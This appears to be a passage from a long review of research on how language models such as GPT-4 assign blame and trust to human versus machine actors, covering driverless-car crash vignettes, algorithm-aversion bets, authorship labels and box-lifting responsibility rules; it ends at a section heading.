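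GPT-4 also distinguished more sharply than people did between a driver who caused a crash and one who was unlucky. It blamed the human driver 4.5 points less in Study 3 than in Study 1, while people blamed the driver 2.2 points less. This is only suggestive evidence that GPT-4's blame depends on the driver's conduct rather than falling reflexively on the human, because the two crashes differ in other ways and the language of GPT-4's prompts also differs.

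### Why GPT-4's effect looks five times as large

Measured by Cohen's d, the bias in Study 3 is about five times as large in GPT-4 as in people (3.05 against 0.59). Measured in points on the scale, it is about twice as large (2.92 against 1.49). The difference comes from the pooled standard deviation, which was about 2.5 points for people and 0.95 for GPT-4:

- People: 1.49 / 2.53 = 0.59
- GPT-4: 2.92 / 0.95 = about 3.1, or 3.05 before rounding

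If we divide GPT-4's gap by the human standard deviation instead, we get 1.15.

Whether GPT or humans show the larger gap can depend on whether it is measured in raw points or as a standardized effect size (d). In Study 3, GPT-3.5's blame gap was smaller than the human gap in points (1.03 against 1.49), but its d was more than twice as large. In Study 1, GPT-4's gap in causal responsibility was also smaller in points (0.41 against 0.68), but its d was twice the human d. The scale's ceiling probably contributed to the Study 1 result, because GPT-4 gave the machine an average of 9.73 out of 10 and had little room to go higher.

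Experiments with more recent models have also found a narrow range of answers. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents built on Llama 3.3 used an average of 2.2 levels of a responsibility scale, while human participants used 4.0. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude could give another person up to 30 cents. They always gave nothing or 15 cents, while people used the whole range.

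A d of 3.05 means that GPT-4's answers to the two prompts hardly overlapped. This matters in practice because nearly every user who asked would have received an answer that leaned the same way, whereas twelve jurors would each bring a different view.

Similarly, a very small p-value shows only that one model responds differently to two particular prompts. Running more sessions would make that conclusion more certain, but would provide no evidence about other models or about a crash described in different words.

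### Who the question names

In Studies 1 and 3, the machine's rating covers "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", while in Study 2 it covers only the car. Chu and colleagues suggest this difference could explain why the models held the machine more responsible in two studies and less responsible in the other.

Suppose a judge thinks that an unlucky driver deserves 5 points of blame, the car's software 3 and the company that built it 7. When asked about the software and the company together, the judge might answer 7, which would look like a bias against machines. If the judge is asked only about the car, the answer is 3, and the same opinions look like a bias against people.

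The models' own explanations fit this account. In Study 2, they often wrote that a driverless car has no intentions, consciousness or moral agency, and that its developers and operators should share the responsibility. The scale had no place to record the developers' share, so a model that gave the car a low rating may still have placed a good deal of blame on the company.

The lane-change crash in Study 3 is fairly similar to the falling-tree crash with a pedestrian. Both involve a swerve, a loss of control and a victim on the sidewalk, and the researchers prompted the models in English both times. GPT-4 held the machine less responsible than the driver after the falling tree and more responsible after the lane change. Study 3's question named the manufacturer, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The lane-change crash was fatal, another driver provoked it, and the question asked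 about causing a death rather than about responsibility in general. The sessions about the automated vehicle also included a description of how such vehicles work. GPT-3.5 showed no gap in Study 1, where the question also named the manufacturer, so naming it did not produce a gap by itself.

People seem less sensitive to whether the question mentions a manufacturer. Hidalgo's participants held the driverless car more responsible even though their question didn't mention one. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 participants six stories each about a driver's mistake and asked how much blame the driver deserved. The participants blamed machine drivers more than human ones, in both easy and difficult situations. But in the experiments by Awad and colleagues, a person and a machine driving alone each got 76 points for the same failure.

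People who blame "the car" may be thinking of its maker, but they can also tell the two apart. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment based on publicized AI failures in which participants attributed more wrongness to the AI system but not to the organization, programmers or users behind it. A rating for a machine, whether from a person or a model, therefore may not include a judgment of the company.

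Study 3 also asks about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" but only about the driver in the human case, even though he works for a supermarket chain that might have hired badly or set a punishing schedule. A fair counterpart would be "the driver and his employer". A better experiment would use one crash and ask, in separate sessions, about the car, the manufacturer, the driver, the employer, the car and manufacturer together, and the driver and employer together. If GPT-4 still gave the car alone more blame than the driver alone, naming the manufacturer in the question couldn't explain the difference.

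The model never had to judge both the person and the machine for the same crash in any of the three studies. Study 1 came close, because its car had a driver and an automated system that shared control. When the system caused the crash, readers might reasonably have wondered whether the driver should have intervened, but the researchers asked only about the system and its manufacturer. Adding one question about the driver would have let them measure how the model divided blame between the driver and the system.

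The GPT studies didn't ask about joint failures, so their findings don't predict how GPT-4 would divide the blame for one. Awad and colleagues found that people mostly blame the driver when both driver and machine fail, and *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found the same. GPT-4 could do so too, even though it rated machines more harshly in the GPT studies.

### Where GPT-4's bias could come from

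GPT-4 may have copied the bias from human text. Both models learned from enormous amounts of writing, and Studies 1 and 2 used crashes from published research. Chu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against simple copying. The models answered differently from people on some questions, such as those about intention and responsibility, and the bias persisted in Study 3, which used a new crash that the models can't have been directly trained on.

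This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had merely memorized the answers, but the bias could still have come from human text. The new crash closely resembles the falling-tree crash, with another vehicle in place of the tree and a death in place of an injury. A model could also pick up a general suspicion of driverless cars from news coverage and online arguments, then apply it to a crash nobody had described before. To test this, researchers would need models trained on different text, for instance with and without discussion of automated vehicles, which is much harder than writing a new vignette.

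Liu and Du proposed that people assign more blame for a machine-caused crash because it makes them feel worse. GPT-4's answers fit this theory well. It reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash than the person's in Study 1 (8.95 against 8.35) and Study 3 (8.50 against 8.11). Chu and colleagues nevertheless doubt that GPT-4 has feelings that could drive its judgments, and a model's numerical rating of its emotions is weak evidence that it has any. The theory also can't explain the human answers in Study 3, where people blamed the machine more but felt no worse about its crash (7.38 against 7.43).

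Hidalgo and colleagues suggested that people judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver because its actions seem more intentional. That can't explain why GPT-4 rated the car's actions as more harmful and less right than the driver's, since it also rated them as less intentional.

The remaining explanation is agency, the capacity to plan and act. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) analyzed answers from 625 British participants about a character called Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions gave the machines different levels of agency and ability to feel. Participants judged nine events, including the falling-tree crash, for wrongness, harm and intention. The more agency a machine seemed to have, the more participants treated it like a person, but describing it as able to feel made no such difference.

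The researchers fitted an equation that predicts how wrong an act seems (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) it seems, all on scales from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

The equations give more weight to harm when the agent is a machine and to intention when it is a person. For a serious accident that nobody intended (H = 0.8, I = 0.1), they give a wrongness of 0.38 for the human and 0.50 for the machine. If the same harm is almost entirely deliberate (I = 0.9), they give 0.82 for the human and 0.77 for the machine. People would therefore judge a machine more harshly after an accident and a person slightly more harshly after deliberate harm. This could help explain why Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a man who chose to rob a bank more than an AI that did so, while Hidalgo's were harder on the driverless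 car in an unlucky accident.

GPT-4's ratings in Study 2 look broadly similar, with the machine rated higher on harm and wrongness and lower on intention. Chu and colleagues doubt that perceived agency explains the models' judgments, because the models didn't mention it when giving their reasons. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of Study 2, in which the models wrote that the car lacks "moral agency" and gave this as a reason to hold it less responsible. Because the lack of agency seems to have lowered the car's responsibility, it may not explain harsher ratings elsewhere, but the models clearly did mention it.

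A model's stated reasons are poor evidence of why it gave a rating. Chu and colleagues usually got the reasons along with or after the rating, and they acknowledge that the models may construct them after the fact. They used a later model, GPT-4o, to summarize and compare the explanations for human and machine drivers, and found no differences that accounted for the bias. For the crash in Study 3, for example, GPT-4 described the same failure in both cases, writing that the driver had been unable to handle the situation safely and that the automated system had failed to handle it safely.

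Chu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments may come from a process of its own, perhaps something that functions like moral reasoning. They argue for this mostly by criticizing the alternatives, and have no direct evidence for it. Researchers could learn more by varying harm and intention across many vignettes and checking whether GPT-4's wrongness ratings weight them according to the human equation for people and the machine equation for machines.

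### Whether a harsher standard for machines is justified

Chu and colleagues call the pattern a bias but leave open whether it is a mistake. People might be right to distrust an unfamiliar technology, or to expect more from an advanced machine than from a person. Harsh judgments could also lead companies to make their cars safer.

The case for holding machines to a higher standard is strongest where a person has an excuse that a machine lacks. A driver surprised by a vehicle changing lanes has only a moment to react and can look in only one direction. An automated car can monitor every side at once and isn't subject to fatigue, so a swerve that would be a forgivable reflex in a driver may be a design failure in the car. A fault in the car's software could also be present in thousands of others, and the manufacturer had years to find it. If GPT-4 reasoned this way, a difference of 2.92 points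 between the unlucky driver and the machine with its manufacturer would be easy to defend.

People may apply a standard of this kind. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) links the blame people assign after a road accident to how capable they think automated vehicles are. Such blame looks more like a judgment about capability than a dislike of machines.

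The harm ratings are harder to justify, because a higher standard of care can make a machine more blameworthy for breaking a pedestrian's leg without making the injury worse. Yet both models in Study 2 rated the self-driving car's action as more harmful than the human driver's, although the crash and the injury were the same. Rachlinski and Wistrich found a similar pattern among 967 trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an identical accident and also treated the injuries it caused as more serious. "Harmful" could include what a crash reveals about future risk, such as a software fault shared by other cars, but that would justify the models' ratings of an action better than the judges' assessments of how serious the injuries were.

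The vignettes give little support for holding the automated car to a higher standard, since they never establish that it could have done better. A model that assumes it could have is filling in a missing fact. The assumption is easy to test by adding a sentence to Study 3 saying that investigators found the crash unavoidable for any driver, human or automated. If GPT-4 then gave both parties the same low rating, its original gap probably reflected expectations about what the machine could do. Those expectations couldn't explain a gap that remained after the change.

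Chu and colleagues worry that people will turn to more powerful models for better moral advice and get more biased judgments, because GPT-4 showed the bias more consistently than GPT-3.5. Two models from one company are a weak basis for predicting a trend. Removing the gap between a model's ratings of people and machines could make the model worse if part of that gap reflects a sensible view of what manufacturers owe the public. A developer who trained a model to rate people and machines identically would be building in a different contested moral position.

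### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these three studies with models released in 2025 or 2026. The results describe two models that OpenAI replaced long ago, and Chu and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for later versions or other companies' models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed with each other in Study 1, so we have little reason to expect every later model to agree with either.

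*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied a related question in newer models, comparing 32 of them with people on judgments of responsibility and blame. On average, the models chose the same level of blame as people about 40 percent of the time, and their rankings of who deserved more blame correlated with human rankings at 0.40. Grok-4.3 did best on both measures, with 60 percent and 0.70. A model can therefore rank the parties roughly as people do while being harsher or more lenient than people are with all of them, much as GPT-4 was harsher than people on both driver and machine in Study 1.

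The type of model may also matter. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to rate how responsible patients were for their own disease on a five-point scale. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 3.91, almost the same as the human average of 3.94, while other models averaged 3.66. Reasoning models might also match people more closely on car crashes, but the questions about patients involved no machine, so the results don't show whether these models would share the bias against driverless cars.

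The studies would be fairly easy to repeat because Chu and colleagues have made their prompts and data public. Repeating them exactly with newer models would show whether the bias persists. Adding a question about the driver to Study 1's machine-caused crash would show how much a model blames a person who was in the car when the automation failed.

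## Whether models treat human and machine actors differently in other tasks

The crash studies can't isolate the effect of calling a driver human or automated, because two of the three asked about the machine together with its manufacturer. Experiments outside driving come closer to changing only the label. They test whether a model judges an act, a prediction or a piece of writing differently when it comes from a machine. None of them measured blame, so they are only indirect evidence about joint failures.

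### The same act by a robot or a person

In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the questionnaires from three earlier studies of how people judge robots. One questionnaire asked whether a robot should apologize, explain itself, ask for help and so on in situations such as knocking a box off a table while trying to grasp it. The researchers compared the models' answers with people's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the cases in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation for GPT-4, the most capable of the five models, averaged 0.82.

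The other two questionnaires used very short vignettes by de Graaf and Malle. In one, a robot nurse brings an ill boy a big present. In another, the managing director asks a robot assistant that is sorting files to get him some lunch, and it replies, "Not now, please." People and models rated how desirable and how intentional each act was, from −5 to 5, and how surprising it was, from 0 to 7. GPT-4's ratings again matched people's well, with an average correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.81 when the vignettes were reworded, so GPT-4 probably hadn't memorized the answers.

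The last test used acts that people had judged differently depending on whether a robot or a human performed them. The researchers gave the models each version in a separate prompt, subtracted one rating from the other, and correlated these differences with the differences in people's ratings. GPT-4's correlation was 0.64 for intention, but only 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise. None of the other models' correlations was statistically significant. The models tended to give an act the same score whether a robot or a human performed it.

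This doesn't show whether the models were fair to robots. Suppose people rate three acts as 1, 2 and 3 points more intentional when a robot performs them, and a model rates the same acts as 3, 2 and 1 points less intentional. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1, even though the model's ratings shift in the opposite direction on every act. The test was also rather insensitive, because each model gave one whole-number answer per question, which can hide a half-point difference. Chu and colleagues, who averaged over many sessions, found small differences in how GPT-4 treated human and machine drivers.

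Of the ratings, intention is the most closely related to blame, since people generally blame deliberate harm more than accidents. GPT-4 also came closest to the human pattern on intention. But many of the vignettes involve no harm, so this result is weak evidence of which actor GPT-4 would blame when harm occurs.

### Trust ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether language models' stated preferences between human experts and algorithms match the preferences shown by their choices, which economists call revealed preferences. In mid-2024 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, a smaller and a larger one from each of four model families.

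To measure stated preferences, researchers asked each model to rate from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. They repeated this 100 times per task. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. This resembles algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms a human. The gap grew when the prompt called the machine an "LLM agent" and shrank, but did not disappear, when the prompt called it an "expert algorithm".

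To measure revealed preferences, the models were shown ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The models then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The six tasks included predicting heart disease and predicting whether an offender would commit another crime.

Bo and colleagues fitted a regression to the bets. The table shows the approximate probability, calculated from the regression coefficients, that a model backs the better predictor in a typical task. The table also includes a January 2026 rerun with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models.

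| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet on an algorithm that was no better than chance over a human who was right nine times out of ten. The label seems to have caused this, because the models generally showed no consistent preference when the researchers called both predictors algorithms. Unlike the smaller models, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the better predictor, though it also gave nearly all of the neutral answers, which the analysis leaves out.

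The two results do not clearly contradict each other. The trust question came without a track record, and someone can trust cardiologists in general while betting on a particular algorithm that has done better than a particular cardiologist. This would not justify betting on the algorithm when the cardiologist had done better. But the bet also involved no real money, so both experiments collected only a model's written answers. Showing the track record before asking for a trust rating would help separate the effect of the record from the effect of the bet.

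Much of this had changed by 2026, when the newer models nearly always picked the better predictor. Their remaining preference for algorithms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). On average, they rated their trust in humans and algorithms about equally, except that GPT-5 slightly favored algorithms. Yet all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance. The averages could still be even if the models rated humans higher less often but by larger margins, and the models did still favor human experts in subjective tasks.

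Bo and colleagues suggest that the models may reason better, or that their training text may reflect the public's more favorable view of AI, but they can't tell which. Models lost a bias of up to 31 points in about a year and a half, so newer ones may also judge machine drivers less harshly than GPT-4 did.

### Reactions to a known mistake

Blame follows a failure, so a study of how models respond to errors is more relevant here than a general trust rating. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had ChatGPT-4 combine two numerical predictions into one. They were interested in business decisions such as pricing, but the experiment used an ordinary forecasting task. The prompt labeled each prediction as coming from a human, a machine-learning model or an unknown source. Before each round, ChatGPT-4 received the previous round's true value and each predictor's performance.

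The researchers measured how much each prediction influenced the final answer. If the two predictions are p₁ and p₂ and the model's answer is f, the weight on the first is:

weight₁ = |p₂ − f| / (|p₁ − f| + |p₂ − f|)

If a human predicts 40, an algorithm predicts 60 and the model answers 55, the human's weight is 5 / (15 + 5), or 25 percent, and the algorithm's is 75 percent.

In Feng and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4 penalized human and algorithmic errors about equally when both predictors made large errors. Each additional unit of error in the previous round reduced a human's weight by 0.289 points and an algorithm's by 0.301. These figures don't support the paper's claim that ChatGPT-4 penalized human errors more severely.

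Predictions labeled human received 1.2 to 2.5 points less weight, out of 100, than predictions from an unknown source, regardless of the size of the error. The machine-learning label made no significant difference. The human label's effect is tiny compared with the variation in individual weights, which typically differed from the regression's estimate by 16 to 21 points. When both predictors made large errors, ChatGPT-4 gave the human's predictions less weight, but its trust scores for the human were not significantly lower.

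If losing influence counts as mild blame, ChatGPT-4 blamed people and algorithms almost equally for the same error. But reducing a forecaster's influence may reflect only an expectation of further mistakes, not criticism.

### Experts, friends and authors

The label "human expert" tells a model that a source is human and that it has expertise. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, separated the two by giving four models yes-or-no questions along with answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. Half of these answers were wrong. When nine sources all gave the same wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models gave that answer 37 percent of the time if the sources were labeled as experts and 16 percent if they were labeled as language models. For moral judgments, the figures were 64 and 39 percent. The models would have given some of these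 wrong answers anyway, but that applies equally to every label.

Friends had no more influence than language models. When a disagreement between a friend and a language model changed the tested model's answer, the change was more often toward the language model. When an expert and a language model disagreed, 81 to 95 percent of changes were toward the expert. Expertise therefore mattered and simply being human gave no advantage, though the experiment had no "expert AI" for comparison.

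The human in a joint failure may be a pilot, a nurse or a car owner. A study that compared "the doctor" with "the AI system" and found a difference could easily be measuring the model's attitude to doctors rather than to people in general.

Models did favor text labeled as human-written in a study of literary style. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They asked 556 people and 13 models to choose between Queneau's version and GPT-4's as the better example of a given style. The models chose GPT-4's text 49 percent of the time without labels, 30 percent with correct labels, and 64 percent with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels thus shifted the models' choices by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. The models' shift was about as large when the labels were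 just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller effect. They had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics, then rate their agreement with each statement under ten different attributions. Attributing a statement to a language model, rather than naming no source, lowered agreement by 0.85 percent for Mistral, 0.53 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 percent for Grok 2. These three models also agreed slightly less when the statement was attributed to "a person". OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more under both attributions.

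In *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a UZH news article about the research, Spitale says the result suggests "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong description of a drop of less than one percent, particularly since naming a human author also lowered the score.

The answer format probably explains much of the difference between these two studies. Haverals and Martin made models choose between two texts they otherwise found about equally good, so a slight preference for human authors could decide many of the choices. Germani and Spitale collected separate ratings, which averaged above 90 percent without a label. Likewise, making a model choose whether to blame the operator or the machine might reveal a large label effect that separate blame ratings would barely show.

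Stating the author's nationality had a far larger effect than describing the author as human. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and at zero when the author was "a person from China". It wrote that a Chinese author should be expected to support Beijing's position. The model rated the statement against the views that the label implied. Labels such as "safety driver" or "autopilot" could affect blame in the same way, by suggesting what each party was supposed to do.

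### From trust to blame

Lower trust in a machine could lead to either more or less blame for its operator, because trust is an expectation about future performance and blame is a criticism of past performance. Suppose a doctor accepts a diagnostic program's advice and misses a tumor. Someone who distrusts such programs might blame the hospital for buying one, or the doctor for relying on it. Someone who thinks highly of doctors might assume that this one had a good reason, or might hold the doctor to a higher standard.

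Experiments with people show that confidence in a machine and blame for its mistakes are only loosely connected. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) describes an earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Yet in the driving experiments by Awad and colleagues, people blamed the machine less than the person when the two shared a car and both failed. Findings by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues on the perceived capability of automated vehicles suggest that higher expectations may also increase blame.

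People can consider one person more responsible than another and still punish both equally. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could give up some of their own pay to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. They punished people who followed an AI's advice as much as those who followed a human's, even though they considered the first group more responsible. They also considered an AI adviser less responsible than a human one. Together, these responsibility judgments look like a mild crumple zone.

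People's judgments of causation don't settle the matter either. In Carro and Lagnado's bank theft experiments, when the AI gave the instruction and the man carried out the hack, participants thought the theft more likely to have happened without the AI (46 on the 100-point scale) than without the man (22). That is a reason to blame the man more, and it is unrelated to trust in machines.

None of the studies of language models asked the same model about both trust and blame, so we can't work out one from the other. The most plausible connection is in cases where the record doesn't show who made the mistake. Suppose a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time and a program that is right 50 percent of the time disagree about whether a patient has heart disease. If their errors are independent, the chance that the doctor is the one who is right is:

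(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A model that favored the program, as the smaller models of 2024 did in their bets, would tend to misidentify which party erred. It could then blame the doctor for overruling the program even if it judged people no more harshly than machines. The models tested in 2026 would rarely make this mistake if they could see both track records. But an accident report may include neither, and the model would then have to rely on its general impression of doctors and programs.

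## The rules models use to divide responsibility among contributors

Even when a record shows exactly what each party did, a judge needs a rule for turning contributions into blame. For example, the judge has to decide whether it matters that one of two equal contributors could have done far more. The clearest evidence on how language models decide comes from two studies about people lifting boxes. The studies involve no machines, so they can't show a bias for or against automation. But they use shared-case allocation and state every contribution in numbers, so researchers can work out which facts affect a model's ratings.

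### The box-lifting task

*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 55 cases from a fictional game show. In each case, two contestants try to lift a box together. A contestant's strength, from 1 to 10, is the most force they can exert, and their effort is the percentage of that strength they use. The lift succeeds if the forces they exert add up to at least the weight of the box.

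The prompt gave each contestant's strength, effort and force, along with the weight of the box and the result. It then asked, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much one contestant was to blame for the loss or should be credited for the victory. In each case, the two contestants had the same strength, the same effort or the same force, which helps show which of the three a model uses. The researchers use "blame" to mean responsibility for a failure, a looser sense than deserved criticism.

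They averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of sampling each answer many times. A 40 percent chance of "5" and a 60 percent chance of "10" therefore counted as 8. They compared the results with human answers that Xiang, Landy and colleagues collected for a 2023 study and with the predictions of seven simple rules.

### Seven rules for assigning blame

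Three of the rules depend only on a contestant's actual actions or traits. Under the force rule, whoever exerted less force is to blame. Under the strength rule, it is whoever was stronger, and under the effort rule, it is whoever tried less hard.

Three other rules are counterfactual. They use the probability that a contestant would have changed the result by trying harder while their partner did the same as before. The researchers treat every higher level of effort, in steps of one percentage point, as equally likely, and find the share that would have lifted the box. The first of these rules blames a contestant more if they could easily have changed the result. The second blames them less if their partner could easily have done so. The third averages the first two. The seventh rule, called the ensemble, averages the effort rule with the third counterfactual rule.

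In an invented example, two contestants try to lift a box that weighs 5. One has strength 8 and uses 25 percent effort, and the other has strength 4 and uses 50 percent effort. Each exerts a force of 2, so together they exert 4 and the lift fails.

The stronger contestant needed to supply a force of 3, which takes at least 37.5 percent effort. Of the 75 higher levels of effort available, from 26 to 100 percent, 63 would have been enough, so P is 63/75, or 0.84. The weaker contestant needed at least 75 percent effort. Of the 50 higher levels available, 26 would have been enough, so P is 26/50, or 0.52.

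The table shows how much responsibility each rule assigns, scaled to a maximum of 10. F is force, S is strength, E is effort as a fraction, and P′ is the partner's value of P.

| Rule | Blame | Stronger contestant | Weaker contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 − F | 8 | 8 |
| Strength | S | 8 | 4 |
| Effort | 10 × (1 − E) | 7.5 | 5 |
| Own counterfactual | 10 × P | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Partner's counterfactual | 10 × (1 − P′) | 4.8 | 1.6 |
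| Both counterfactuals | Average of the two above | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Ensemble | Average of effort and both counterfactuals | 7.05 | 4.2 |

Only the force rule assigns the two contestants equal blame. The other six assign more to the stronger contestant, who held back more and could more easily have made the lift succeed.

### People judge effort, models judge force

When two contestants exerted equal force and failed, people blamed the stronger one more, but Xiang and colleagues found that all three models blamed the two about equally.

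When the contestants made equal effort, people blamed them about equally, but the models gave more blame to the weaker contestant, who produced less force. When the contestants were equally strong, people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all blamed the one who did less, while GPT-4o-mini blamed both equally.

The ensemble rule fits the human answers very well, with correlations of 0.92 for blame and 0.90 for credit. The force rule best fits the answers of each of the three models across failures and successes combined. Its correlations with GPT-4's answers are 0.71 for blame and 0.82 for credit.

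In a second experiment, models and people chose how large a bonus each contestant should get. The models' choices again followed force, while people's followed effort alone almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes.

The force rule could hurt an operator who had little control. Suppose the weaker contestant in the example has a strength of only 1 and tries as hard as possible, while the stronger one still uses 25 percent effort. The force rule gives 9 points of blame to the contestant who did everything they could and 8 to the one who held back. The ensemble rule gives them 0.8 and 7.95. The experiment included no case quite like this, because its contestants always matched on one of the three quantities, but the models did blame the weaker of two people who had tried equally hard.

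### Ten models from three companies

*Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the responsibility experiment to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The table shows how closely each model's ratings follow the force rule and the ensemble rule.

| Model | Failures: force | Failures: ensemble | Successes: force | Successes: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
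| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The force rule fits the blame ratings better than the other six rules for seven of the ten models, all except GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models. The smaller Qwen model's correlation of −0.78 means that it gave more blame to contestants who had exerted more force, as if it were assigning credit. No rule explains the larger Qwen model's blame ratings well.

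For successes, several rules fit about equally well, and GPT-4o's credit ratings fit the average of the two counterfactual rules better than the force rule (0.72 against 0.58). So the finding that models judge by force applies mainly to failures, which are the cases that matter for blame.

Larger models agreed with people more closely about failures, but most still followed force more than the ensemble rule. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer immediately with a number. The prompt stated each contestant's force, whereas the counterfactual rules take several steps of arithmetic. Neither study tested a model that reasons before answering, which might do that arithmetic or might just pick out that one contestant was hardly trying.

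### Why models and people disagree about failures

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have been avoided than how a success could have been lost. The rules themselves are a simpler explanation.

After a successful lift, the counterfactual rules base credit on what would have happened if a contestant had tried less hard. A contestant who exerted a force of 2 could have exerted any smaller force, down to 0, however strong they were. Credit therefore depends only on the two forces and the weight of the box, and apart from rounding, the contestant who exerted more force never gets less credit. After a failed lift, the rules base blame on what would have happened if a contestant had tried harder. The same contestant could have exerted anything from 2 up to their full strength, so blame also depends on how strong they were.

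A model that based its judgments only on force would therefore appear to reason counterfactually about successes but not about failures, even if it did so in neither case.

The bonus experiment also suggests that failure only partly explains why the models' ratings differ from people's. After failures, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.20 for blame but 0.70 for bonuses. The bonuses people assigned depended on effort, which tends to rise and fall with force. Their blame also depended on who could have done more, which the models mostly left out.

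Xiang and colleagues offer several possible reasons why models' ratings differ from people's. People may value effort because it shows a willingness to contribute and because those who try hard tend to improve. Text on the internet may put more emphasis on results. The models may also be unable to apply counterfactual reasoning here, or may not treat it as relevant. The researchers propose adding a sentence to the prompt that makes effort matter, such as one saying that the contestants will work together again. If that made a model's ratings match people's, the model's preference for force would be a default that is easy to override.

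### Strength and effort in a supervised system

For a person supervising a machine, strength could mean what they were still able to do at the critical moment, given their skill, the controls and the warning time. Effort would be how much of that ability they used. In these terms, Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, had considerable strength but made little effort, because she was looking toward her phone. A driver who regains control half a second before impact has almost no strength, however hard they try.

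An automated car's strength could be what its sensors and brakes are capable of, but effort has no obvious counterpart. The nearest equivalent is the difference between what the equipment could do and what its designers set it up to do. Uber's car had working brakes, but Uber had designed its system not to use them in an emergency. If that counts as low effort, it was Uber's low effort, so the company would be to blame under the effort rule.

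It may be better to compare the contributors' capabilities directly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on formal rules for assigning responsibility, describes a case where two agents are equally likely not to brake and a collision follows. It argues that the agent who could have avoided the collision entirely should bear more responsibility. This rule works for a person or a machine because it doesn't require either to have tried to avoid the collision.

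Supervising an automated system differs from the box-lifting contest in other ways too. A supervisor is a backup, so one party braking in time is usually enough, whereas contestants add their forces together. An automated system that warns late also reduces what its supervisor can do, while a contestant's strength is fixed. Finally, a safety driver has a specific duty to catch the system's mistakes, but the contestants all have the same job.

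The most serious difference is that force always helps in box lifting. In Awad and colleagues' "bad intervention" crash, the driver who acts kills the pedestrian. The force rule gives less blame to whoever does more, so taken literally it would give less blame to the driver who swerved than to the one who stayed in lane. A sensible version would have to count force toward the harm separately from force toward preventing it. Nobody has tested how models do this, so the box-lifting results apply best to cases in which both parties failed to act.

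### Duty and control

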